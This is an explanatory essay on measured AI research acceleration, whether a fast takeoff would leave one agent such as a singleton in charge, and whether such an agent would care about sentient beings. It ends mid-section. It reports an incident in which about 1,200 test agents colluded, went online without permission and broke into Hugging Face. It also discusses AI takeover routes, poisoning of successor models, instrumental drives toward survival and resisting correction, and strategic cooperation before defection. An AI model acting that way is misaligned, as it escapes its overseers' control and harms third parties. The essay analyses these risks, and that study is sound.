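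In one comparison, Naam looks at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Inside OpenAI, this length grew between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend implies or than *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement, predicted. Naam finds that the gap between the forecasts and the data is widening. In his September post, he had already read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat.

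This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a test score as a direct measure of useful work. It less clearly contradicts METR's finding about Anthropic. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published the kind of detail OpenAI has. AI can also fall short of a very fast forecast and still improve faster than it used to. METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those while the messy work at OpenAI changes much less.

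The feedback loop depends less on messy work than the wider economy does, but AI research still includes some, such as choosing which problem to work on and noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had not yet come out, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the internal models METR studied. Still, the result fits METR's picture of research in which AI does a great deal of the work and people supply much of the judgement.

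Public tests are also becoming less useful for settling the disagreement. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks it can do and some it can't, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much, and an apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. The problem remained on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post by METR researchers, said that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

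Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that more frequent model releases can also make progress look faster even if it isn't. It corrects for this by drawing a line between each record-setting model and the next, so that measured capability rises gradually instead of jumping on release days.

Another objection is that Anthropic may partly be buying its acceleration, if its spending on compute has grown even faster than its progress. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic also needs chips to run the AI agents that assist its researchers. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi also quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outside users do. The objection is worth taking seriously because Garicano and Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. If it is right, the acceleration is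 still real, but it depends on money continuing to come in.

### From a doubling to an explosion

Progress that used to take two years still takes one year at double the pace, so a doubling is not yet an intelligence explosion, even in the wider sense.

METR's figure also compares two average speeds, one before October 2025 and one after. A single year of data isn't enough to tell whether the speed will keep rising. If the pace stays at twice the old one, each further year brings another two years' worth of progress. If the pace doubles again every time the company completes two years' worth of old progress, the next two years' worth take six months and the two after that take three months. This second kind of growth would be singular, reaching infinity within a year.

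Both versions fit a doubling over the past year. Cotra is describing the second when she writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi also thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI research that needs no people less than a year away. Both present these as extrapolations, not firm predictions. A second doubling would start to distinguish the two versions, but nobody has observed one.

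If Cotra is right that the easy ideas run out, Anthropic's progress should gradually slow again once its models stop improving as research assistants. So if progress is still at twice its earlier pace in late 2027, with staff and chips growing no faster than before, AI will have become considerably more helpful in the meantime.

The doubling doesn't show that the process could sustain itself, because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing the whole time. METR found only that training compute did not grow faster than before, not that it stayed constant. No company has tried to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

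The staff polls allow a rough comparison with the threshold of 15% more research productivity for each point on the capability index. Staff reported a gain from the newest internal model twice as large as the gain from Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is five points better, the increase is about 15% per point, right at the threshold. If it is ten points better, the increase is only about 7% per point, and the effect would fade. The polls are too unreliable to show which of these is the case. The same calculation with a proper measure of productivity would be one of the most useful things an AI company could publish.

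METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that better models will speed up research even more. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. The forecasting record is also a reason to avoid confident predictions of either fast or slow progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has studied these questions closely, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

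## Whether a fast transition would leave one agent in charge

A company whose AI research sped up before anyone else's might pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it, or its rivals might copy its methods, buy more chips and catch up within months. People who expect an intelligence explosion to end with a single ruler of the world assume that the lead would be large enough, and last long enough, for the company to take control.

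### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a parliament, a machine, or a whole population that has come to share the same goals.

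A world government is the obvious example of a singleton, but only if it can enforce its decisions on everyone within reach. Bostrom says it wouldn't be one if there were independent space colonies nearby. The United Nations isn't a singleton, because its members keep their own armies and five of them can veto the Security Council's decisions.

A treaty could be a singleton without any government above the countries that signed it. If all countries agree to inspect one another and act together against violators, can reliably defeat even the strongest violator, and have a treaty that covers most of the disputes that matter, they are acting as one agency. A treaty about a single technology isn't enough. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal that the Soviet Union rejected, would have put nuclear technology under an international body. It might have prevented the nuclear arms race, but countries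 could still have fought with other weapons.

A superintelligent machine is a singleton only if nobody can threaten it or block its plans. A system that its owners can switch off doesn't qualify, and neither does the strongest of several rival systems.

It is harder to say whether many copies of one AI would act as one agent. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, points out that the copies could together achieve more than the rest of humanity without having any strategic advantage, because different customers might control them. It also depends on the copies' goals. Copies that all want the world to be a certain way have little to fight over, but copies that each want resources for themselves are rivals, even though their goals are worded identically.

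So a singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than an AI or a tyranny, and its citizens could pursue as many different aims as people in a liberal democracy do now. An AI singleton might only guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, inefficient and meddlesome just because large human bureaucracies often are.

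### What a singleton could fix, and what it could ruin

The main reason to want a singleton is that independent powers can all end up worse off even when each acts sensibly. In an arms race, every country arms itself because the others might, and they all pay for weapons even if there is never a war. A singleton could make sure that nobody gains by breaking an agreement to disarm. Bostrom also mentions a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival space colonists use up the resources of the cosmos in their rush to get ahead.

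A good singleton could also protect people from a bad one. If one state or company gained a huge technological advantage, it might keep the benefits for itself or use its advantage to harm everyone else. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

Countries can solve some of these problems without a singleton, though. They used a treaty to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world authority forcing them to. The case for a singleton is strongest where cheating is tempting and hard to detect, and where a single violation could be disastrous.

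The main reason to fear a singleton is that nothing outside it could correct its mistakes. By contrast, when one of many states goes wrong, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, foreign inventions gradually reach it, and more successful societies show its people that things could be better. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start a terrible war, and in some situations so could trying to prevent one.

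The mistakes might also be permanent. Value lock-in means one set of values stays in power for a very long time. This is hard for human regimes because rulers die and their successors disagree. An AI could store its goals as data, keep many copies, and compare them to find and repair any changes. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable forever.

Lock-in could be dangerous even if the people responsible meant well. If well-meaning people had fixed the world's values in 1700, they might have preserved slavery. A singleton would therefore need some way to discover and correct its moral mistakes, and Bostrom suggests that a good one might maintain a variety of societies. But if people can easily correct a singleton's values, someone can probably also make them worse.

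Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend seems like weak evidence that a singleton will follow. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up, so political power hasn't simply become more concentrated. Lie detection and surveillance technology would help a central authority, but cryptography could make central control harder.

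Bostrom's "eventually" could also mean thousands of years, and his claim doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. An explosion would matter because it might produce a singleton suddenly, before people had agreed on whether they wanted one or what kind.

### From a lead to control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom linked a fast transition to one agent taking charge through a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. In Katja Grace's summary, a project gets this advantage if the gap between it and its rivals becomes big enough, and a faster transition widens the gap. The leader also benefits if ideas spread slowly, and is hurt if governments seize the winnings. Bostrom found that the leader in past technological races was usually a few months to a few years ahead, which would be decisive only if a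 great deal happened in that time.

The leader would also have to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a group of people to form a singleton if it had the chance. One member of the reading group explained this by different attitudes to risk. The United States would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of world supremacy or destruction, but an AI that didn't mind risk might take it.

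It isn't clear that the American nuclear monopoly was decisive. Another member argued that the United States could have bombed the main Soviet cities and then dominated the world. A third replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it. If that is right, even a four-year monopoly on a revolutionary weapon may not be enough to dominate the world.

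The Spanish conquests in America are a better precedent for a small group taking control. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. They had much help from European diseases and from local peoples who hated their rulers, which seems to weaken the comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the same discussion that an AI could find allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a war between groups of people, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the war ended.

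### What a seven-week lead is worth

Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Suppose two companies progress at the same speed, with one seven weeks ahead. The leader automates its research and starts progressing ten times as fast. Seven weeks later, its rival reaches the same point and speeds up by the same amount. By then the gap between them has grown from seven weeks of progress to 70, measured at the old pace.

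The effect of this on software depends on how fast efficiency was improving before. If it doubled every six months, as Forethought estimated, the leader's advantage at the moment its rival speeds up would be as follows:

| Lead on the calendar | Pace unchanged | Twice the pace | Ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.2 times as efficient | 1.5 times | 6.4 times |
| Four months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | about 100 times |

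METR thinks Anthropic has reached about double the old pace. At that speed, even a four-month lead gives an advantage of only 2.5 times, but at ten times the old pace, the same lead could be overwhelming.

These figures assume that the pace of progress jumps to its new level overnight. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress takes about 17 months of full automation to become ten times as fast. By then, a rival following the same path seven weeks behind would be progressing more than five times as fast. With their values, the leader's software would be about 4.8 times as efficient as its rival's.

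More generally, if two companies follow the same path seven weeks apart, the gap between them is always the progress the leader made in the last seven weeks. The gap grows while progress speeds up and shrinks once it slows down. If progress stops at some ceiling, the rival reaches it seven weeks after the leader and the gap closes. A leader that wanted lasting control would therefore have to use its advantage during the fast period, for example by stopping its rivals from advancing further.

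Developing superintelligence first would also not by itself put one agent in charge. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if the United States developed it a week before China, this wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme, and that China would probably keep its power if its systems always stayed nearly as good. *The Polarity Problem* compares how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power with how long the next one takes to arrive. One agent is likely to end up in charge if the first AI can become strong enough to block the second before the second can defend itself.

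### Secrecy, theft and chips

The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but companies currently learn a lot from one another. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that smaller companies can get several times as much out of their compute by training their models on the outputs of larger companies' models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have done this illicitly with its models. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding by Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones.

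Four months is a short lag at today's pace. But the figure is based on released models, and companies also use better models internally. A leader could keep its best systems to itself to stop rivals from training on their outputs, but it would give up revenue that could have paid for more chips. KatjaGrace doubts that this would usually be a close decision. A lone inventor of writing, for example, would have been foolish to keep it secret and try to seize power with it.

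Theft could end the lead much faster. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that copied them would have the leader's current system without doing any of the research. The rival might still need time to get the system working on different chips, or to accept that its own approach had fallen behind. It would also have to keep stealing new versions, because if the leader were moving ten times as fast, each copy would be out of date within weeks.

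Chips can make up for worse software. If the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its number of chips multiplied by its software efficiency, a rival with 6.4 times as many chips could match the leader in the seven-week example. A government might get that many by taking over several companies' data centres. The leader also has to keep its own chips running, in large data centres that need a lot of electricity and are easy to find. A project that depends on such data centres seems much less likely to escape the authorities' notice than the small secret project Bostrom worried about.

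Even an agent that kept its lead would still have to turn better software into power over other people. Chan and colleagues say that superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies must follow regulations. If a new weapon takes two years to build, a rival seven weeks behind has plenty of time to respond. A short lead is much more useful in cyberattacks or persuasion, where the leader could act without building anything physical.

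### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether one project could outgrow everyone else, starting on a blog in 2008 and continuing in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "FOOM". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he explains that "fast" means weeks or hours. He adds that the resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technologies that would take people decades to develop.

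Hanson also expects very fast growth. As quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he thinks the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards it might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years today. The disagreement is mostly about where the growth would happen. Hanson thinks it would be spread over many companies that trade with and learn from each other. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his picture to the Industrial Revolution, in which different people's inventions built on one another, from gears to steam engines to railways.

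Hanson's main evidence is the history of innovation. In *AI Risk Again*, he argues that individual ventures and inventions have consistently been small compared with the world economy. To overtake the whole economy, one AI project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation that improved many abilities at once, and keep it secret for a long time. Hanson considers each of these conditions rare and the combination rarer still. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most innovation consists of many little things, and that citations show no academic field in which progress comes mainly in large lumps. KatjaGrace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more.

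The best reply to Hanson is that automated research could turn one company into something like an economy of its own. Companies usually have to trade because they can't do everything themselves. A laboratory with the equivalent of millions of top researchers could divide the work among its own AI systems and immediately share every discovery internally. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders can't see. If most useful research happened inside one such laboratory, we could no longer learn much from Hanson's evidence about ordinary companies.

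The history of AI since the debate supports each side on a different point. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was a single design that improved systems for language, images and much else, so Hanson was probably wrong to play down the importance of overall design. But Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and many others built their own systems with it, so the benefits of even this large innovation spread. Events so far fit Hanson's account better than a takeoff in weeks or hours, although during this period people did most of the research and companies had good reasons to sell their best models.

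Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified a similar objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and that a thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a company that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its property confiscated than to conquer anyone.

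This calculation now looks less reassuring. A company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same size, and the table above gives a hundredfold gain in software efficiency for a four-month lead at ten times the normal pace. The comparison is rough, because software efficiency isn't the same as economic output. Another member of the group objected that a project could win with much less than half of the world economy if it controlled the right part, such as the armed forces. Christiano himself now expects much faster change. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 he predicted a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months and called for a pause. His point about confiscation still seems right, as long as the government notices in time and is stronger than the company.

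### Drexler's separate services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that superhuman AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems translate, design chips or test code, and each stops when its limited task is done. AI research is also a collection of such tasks. Automating them would speed up the development of new services without producing a single machine that rewrites itself and pursues its own plans. People could then have superhuman help with almost anything without any AI being in a position to rule.

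This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence necessarily means one powerful mind with one set of goals. But buyers may prefer systems that can manage a long project alone, because combining many narrow services takes time and effort. AI companies are already moving toward such systems. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could do only seconds-long research tasks in 2023 and can now do tasks that take experts hours to days. They also report that some research staff hand all their coding to teams of AI systems.

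Separate AI systems may also collude. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI tested the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Drexler argued that designers could prevent such collusion by using systems with different designs, information and goals. The incident doesn't refute his argument, because the OpenAI agents were in the same test and had much in common. But it shows that telling agents to work alone, or trying to keep them apart, isn't enough to prevent collusion.

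Another, simpler problem is that one company or government could own all the services. The arrangement Drexler describes would make an AI less likely to become a singleton by itself, but it would do little to stop people from using AI services to create one.

### Vinding's objection: power belongs to a civilisation

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) that discussions of an intelligence explosion confuse two meanings of "intelligence", the thinking ability of a single mind and the ability to achieve goals in general. Human brains have changed little over the last several thousand years, but our ability to achieve goals has increased enormously, mostly because of tools, accumulated knowledge and the division of labour. No one person, however clever, could build a computer from raw materials.

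Vinding argues that a machine better than any individual person at designing machines would still be far less capable than the civilisation that made it. It would need mines, chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. He therefore expects progress to continue across the whole economy, and thinks one system is very unlikely to get far ahead of all the others.

This goes further than Chollet's objection that no mind improves alone, because it would apply even to a system that could improve its own thinking. It counts strongly against stories in which a program in a basement takes over the world within days.

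The argument is less convincing against a takeover by a system that already has access to the economy, because such a system could control a civilisation without being able to replace it. Kings taxed farmers without knowing how to farm, and Pizarro ruled an empire he could not have built. An AI could pay, persuade or threaten people to keep the factories running. It is also misleading to compare millions of AIs doing research with one clever individual, because they would have their own division of labour and could share knowledge much faster than people do. But people would have some power to resist until the AIs could build and run the physical tools they depend on.

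### Taking control without outgrowing the world

Most of these objections are about whether one project could become more productive than everyone else combined. Someone might be able to take control with much less. Chan and colleagues point out that states, companies and branches of government can keep one another, and the people inside them, in check only as long as nobody is far better than everyone else at both planning and acting. They worry that an intelligence explosion could remove this condition in several ways:

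- A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.
- People with privileged or secret access to the best systems could target key decision-makers with persuasive messages.
- A government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

The last of these doesn't require a foreign rival to fall behind. Coups often fail because soldiers or officials refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did those people's jobs, a small group would have fewer people to win over. Taking control of one powerful country wouldn't by itself make the group a singleton, but it would give the group that country's chips, factories and army.

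An AI system could also spread its influence through its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system doing AI research could "poison" the development of later systems, and Ord has a similar concern. If many models used by different customers secretly shared one goal, they might count as a single agency even though nobody had chosen to create one.

Chan and colleagues note that the mere expectation of a decisive lead could encourage rivals to threaten or attack the leader before it got too far ahead. A country that believed it would lose everything in a few months might take risks that would otherwise make no sense. A race to become the singleton could therefore end in a war with no winner.

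A fast transition might not leave one agent in charge if AI capabilities spread quickly, because rivals would keep the means to resist. AI might also help defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity, where both can work at the speed of software. But wide access isn't safe in every field. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Spreading AI capabilities more evenly could therefore prevent one group from taking control while giving many more people the means to cause a catastrophe.

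### Whether the speed matters

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people worry too much about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most areas within relatively few years anyway. In three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving extremely hard mathematical problems, and most people don't call that an explosion. Smith had made the same point in September when he introduced Naam's post on his blog, writing that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not AI "explodes into an actual god in 2027".

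He also thinks slowing down would achieve little. If an explosion starts at some threshold of ability, steady progress will eventually reach it. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He doesn't expect alignment research to keep up once an explosion has begun.

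Smith is probably right that the final level of ability doesn't depend much on the speed of the transition, but the distribution of power along the way does. If a rival is four months behind at today's pace of progress, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient, and the rival can make up for this by buying more chips. At ten times that pace, the same lag makes the leader's software about a hundred times as efficient. Several competing powers would probably reach the final level in a slow transition, while a single company or state might reach it in a fast one.

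A singleton could also form gradually, through a treaty, a series of mergers or one country's growing dominance, so slow progress doesn't guarantee a balance of power. But people would have more time to see the singleton coming and to influence what kind it was. A delay of two to five years therefore seems more valuable than Smith suggests, since governments could use it to agree on inspections and on limits to what any one company or country may do with its lead.

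## Whether a singleton would care about sentient beings

People who hope for a benevolent singleton usually hope it will do what its makers intend, be good for humans, and be good for every sentient being, including many animals and possibly some digital minds. It could achieve the first without the second, or the second without the third.

If a small group builds a singleton to keep itself in power, and it carries out the group's wishes perfectly, it would be terrible for almost everyone else. A singleton that serves all of humanity could end human poverty and disease while building more factory farms, if people still want cheap meat. People already slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, and more than 100 billion farmed fish, according to *Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues.

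A singleton could also be good for sentient beings as a whole but bad for humans. David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects a full superintelligence to be benevolent, but sees no clear reason why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to walk the Earth in our present form.

### Why intelligence need not bring benevolence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent mind could use this skill to cure diseases, count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate digits of pi forever.

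The word "almost" allows for some unusual exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about suffering and still have no wish to prevent it. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume to be right, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

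The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form, in which almost any goal is compatible with almost any intelligence in every environment, from a weak form, in which they are compatible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong form. For example, if others can inspect a machine's goals and will trade only with machines that keep their promises, a clever machine might make promise-keeping one of its final goals. A singleton would not need to trade with anyone, so this pressure would mostly disappear once it was in charge.

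The orthogonality thesis defeats the simple argument that a machine would be kind because it was intelligent, but it doesn't establish how likely a benevolent superintelligence is. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build one that cared only about digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. This is less obvious now, because developers train their systems on human writing and then reward helpful answers, so the resulting goals aren't random. Making a system care only about digits of pi would also take more control over its goals than developers have.

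### Why most goals would be dangerous

A machine that didn't care about us might sound harmless, like a calculator. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is a reason to think otherwise. Agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones:

- **Survival**, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists.
- **Keeping its present goal**, because a future self with a different goal would stop working on this one.
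- **More intelligence and better technology**, because both make most goals easier to achieve.
- **More resources**, because matter and energy are useful for almost anything.

Even a modest goal can give a machine reason to acquire unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking uses up nothing the machine values, it has no reason to stop. A machine whose goals concerned only one planet could still want the resources of other planets, to build defences or calculate better plans.

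A machine that aims to calculate digits of pi could use the land and energy that people, farms and forests use now, and people might also try to switch it off. Bostrom points out that it might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and act against them when it expected more digits without them. Good behaviour from a system that people can still control is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave as a singleton.

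The argument applies best to agents with open-ended goals. Drexler's limited services, which stop when a task is done, would have much less reason to gather resources. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as an agent that has good advisers and doesn't need more intelligence of its own, or one whose competitors have already taken everything worth having. Several of these exceptions would not apply to a singleton, which has no serious competitors and could expand with little effort once its technology was good enough.

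A benevolent singleton would have the same reasons as any other to gather resources and protect its goals. If its makers got those goals slightly wrong, it would have a reason to resist correction, and the mistake could become permanent, an outcome known as value lock-in.

### Pearce's argument from understanding

Pearce grants that intelligence and benevolence seem unrelated at first. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer, and don't care. He replies that IQ tests measure only part of intelligence. What he calls "full-spectrum" superintelligence would also understand minds from the inside. His argument runs roughly like this:

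1. Suffering is a real feature of the world, as objective as the mass of an electron.
2. A mind that can't grasp a basic feature of the world isn't a full superintelligence.
3. Grasping suffering means representing what it is like for the being that suffers. A full superintelligence would do this for every being, without favouring its own point of view.
4. Agony includes the sense that it ought to stop. People whose hand is in a fire pull it out without consulting a theory of ethics.
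5. A full superintelligence would therefore respond to anyone's suffering much as it would to its own.

Pearce's model for caring about other sentient beings is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone else get hurt may feel pain themselves. He thinks a being with a perfected form of this ability couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. Compared with such a being, perhaps "we're all quasi-sociopaths", because we don't take in most of the suffering around us.

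Whether a superintelligence must understand suffering through first-hand experience is partly a matter of definition, and a machine could take over the world without meeting Pearce's definition. Pearce accepts this, and describes an unfeeling machine that might fill the universe with bliss or misery, depending on its program, without understanding the difference.

The step from understanding to action is the most doubtful. Pearce has to say that no being could understand pain perfectly and still be indifferent to it. Whether he is right depends on what "understand" means.

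Understanding pain might mean knowing exactly what it is like without being in pain at the time. People can remember a terrible toothache calmly, and some patients with brain damage report that they feel pain but don't mind it. This kind of understanding doesn't seem to guarantee any wish to help, and a torturer could use it to hurt people more effectively.

Full understanding might instead mean feeling the other being's pain. This would give the superintelligence a strong reason to stop its own pain, but helping the victim is only one way to do that. A mirror-touch synaesthete can leave the room, and a machine that can edit itself could switch the feeling off. Pearce could rightly reply that the machine would then no longer understand fully, but the pain itself gives it no reason to go on understanding. It would already have to be benevolent, either wanting to stay exposed to other beings'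 pain or caring about them whether or not it felt their pain.

Pearce recognises a related gap in the argument, which is that everyone may seek their own happiness without seeking everyone's. His example is Genghis Khan. He relies on impartial understanding to close the gap. But a being that understood every point of view would also understand the pleasure of the cruel, and would still need some way to weigh one experience against another. Pearce leaves open, for instance, how to weigh the intensity of experiences against their number.

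So a powerful but indifferent being seems possible. Pearce's argument works better as a suggestion about how to design such a being. One that felt others' pain and didn't want to lose that feeling would probably be much kinder than we are, but somebody would have to choose to make it that way.

### Whether better reasoning finds moral truth

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it would discover mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would disagree with people only where people were mistaken.

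A machine that learned a moral truth might not act on it, just as people can learn a theorem without wanting anything as a result. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that moral realism isn't enough to conclude that the machine would act. That conclusion also requires moral cognitivism, roughly the view that moral claims are beliefs a mind can get right or wrong, and moral internalism, the view that accepting a moral truth brings some motivation to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three views.

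The content of the moral truths also matters. If they required terrible punishments for every wrongdoer, a perfectly moral singleton would be frightening. Someone who gave a 50% chance to each of the three philosophical views, and to the true morality being kind to sentient beings, would give all four together only about a 6% chance if they were independent. They probably aren't independent, but each extra assumption makes the conclusion less certain.

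An internalist would say that a being couldn't fully understand that cruelty is wrong and remain completely unmoved. Others would say that it could remain unmoved, knowing this only as a fact about a set of rules, as a tourist knows the local table manners.

Bostrom doesn't need to settle this dispute. He argues that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but it wouldn't stop him from making excellent plans. *Against Coercion* avoids the problem only by assuming that the AI is a genuine moral agent, and a singleton might not be one.

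### Whether computers can feel, and Pearce's biological alternative

Pearce doesn't expect digital computers to reach full-spectrum superintelligence, because he doubts they can be conscious. His main reason is the binding problem. Different parts of the brain process colour, edges and motion, yet a person sees a single red ball flying past. Pearce thinks a program running on an ordinary computer is only a collection of separate operations, with no single subject for whom anything could matter. He compares it to the population of China, which doesn't become one mind however well its members communicate.

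Separate neurons seem to face the same problem, so Pearce has to explain how brains solve it. He suggests that they do so through quantum coherence, in which many parts of the brain very briefly behave as one physical system. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat would destroy this coherence within about a ten-trillionth of a second, which seems far too quick for a brain to use it. Pearce answers that the brain might run through a rapid sequence of coherent states, with signals from the senses selecting which ones occur. He admits that this isn't a mainstream view, and says future experiments on quantum interference should be able to test it.

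Functionalists reply more generally that consciousness depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of, so replacing neurons with silicon parts that did the same job would leave the person's experience unchanged. Pearce objects that this assumes we already know which features of a neuron matter. The objection is reasonable, but it shows only that digital consciousness is uncertain, not that it is impossible.

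Pearce also argued that unfeeling machines would be bad at predicting people, because they would have to work from physics or crude regularities in behaviour. Language models have since learned to discuss feelings fluently from text, although nobody has solved the binding problem. He did say it was safest to be agnostic about whether such machines would ever match human mind-reading.

If Pearce is right that digital computers can't be sentient, his argument for benevolence can't apply to a singleton that runs on ordinary chips, which is the kind of singleton an intelligence explosion would probably produce. If he is wrong, digital minds may be able to suffer, and a benevolent singleton would have to consider them too.

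Pearce's own hopes rest on biological minds, which he expects people to enhance by editing their genes, connecting their brains to computers and using AI as a tool. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) describes the goal as "Turing plus Shulgin", after the computing pioneer and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist known for exploring psychedelic drugs. Pearce's *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* claims that only biological enhancement can cure our lack of empathy.

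Pearce points out that biological enhancement can have unwanted effects. Mice with extra copies of one gene learned better but became more sensitive to pain. The hormone oxytocin increases trust, but it can make people favour their own group. Many people would refuse treatment, and those with the least empathy might see the least reason to accept it.

A bigger problem is that Pearce thinks enhancement through successive generations of children could take hundreds or even thousands of years. Adults could edit their own genes sooner, but he still expects people to kill and abuse billions of humans and other animals before these methods could stop them. If a human generation takes 25 years and a large training run takes three months, an AI company could complete about 100 training runs, one after another, per human generation. So unless AI progress stalls or people hold it back, enhanced humans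 would probably arrive too late to determine what the first singleton was like.

### Asking what people would want

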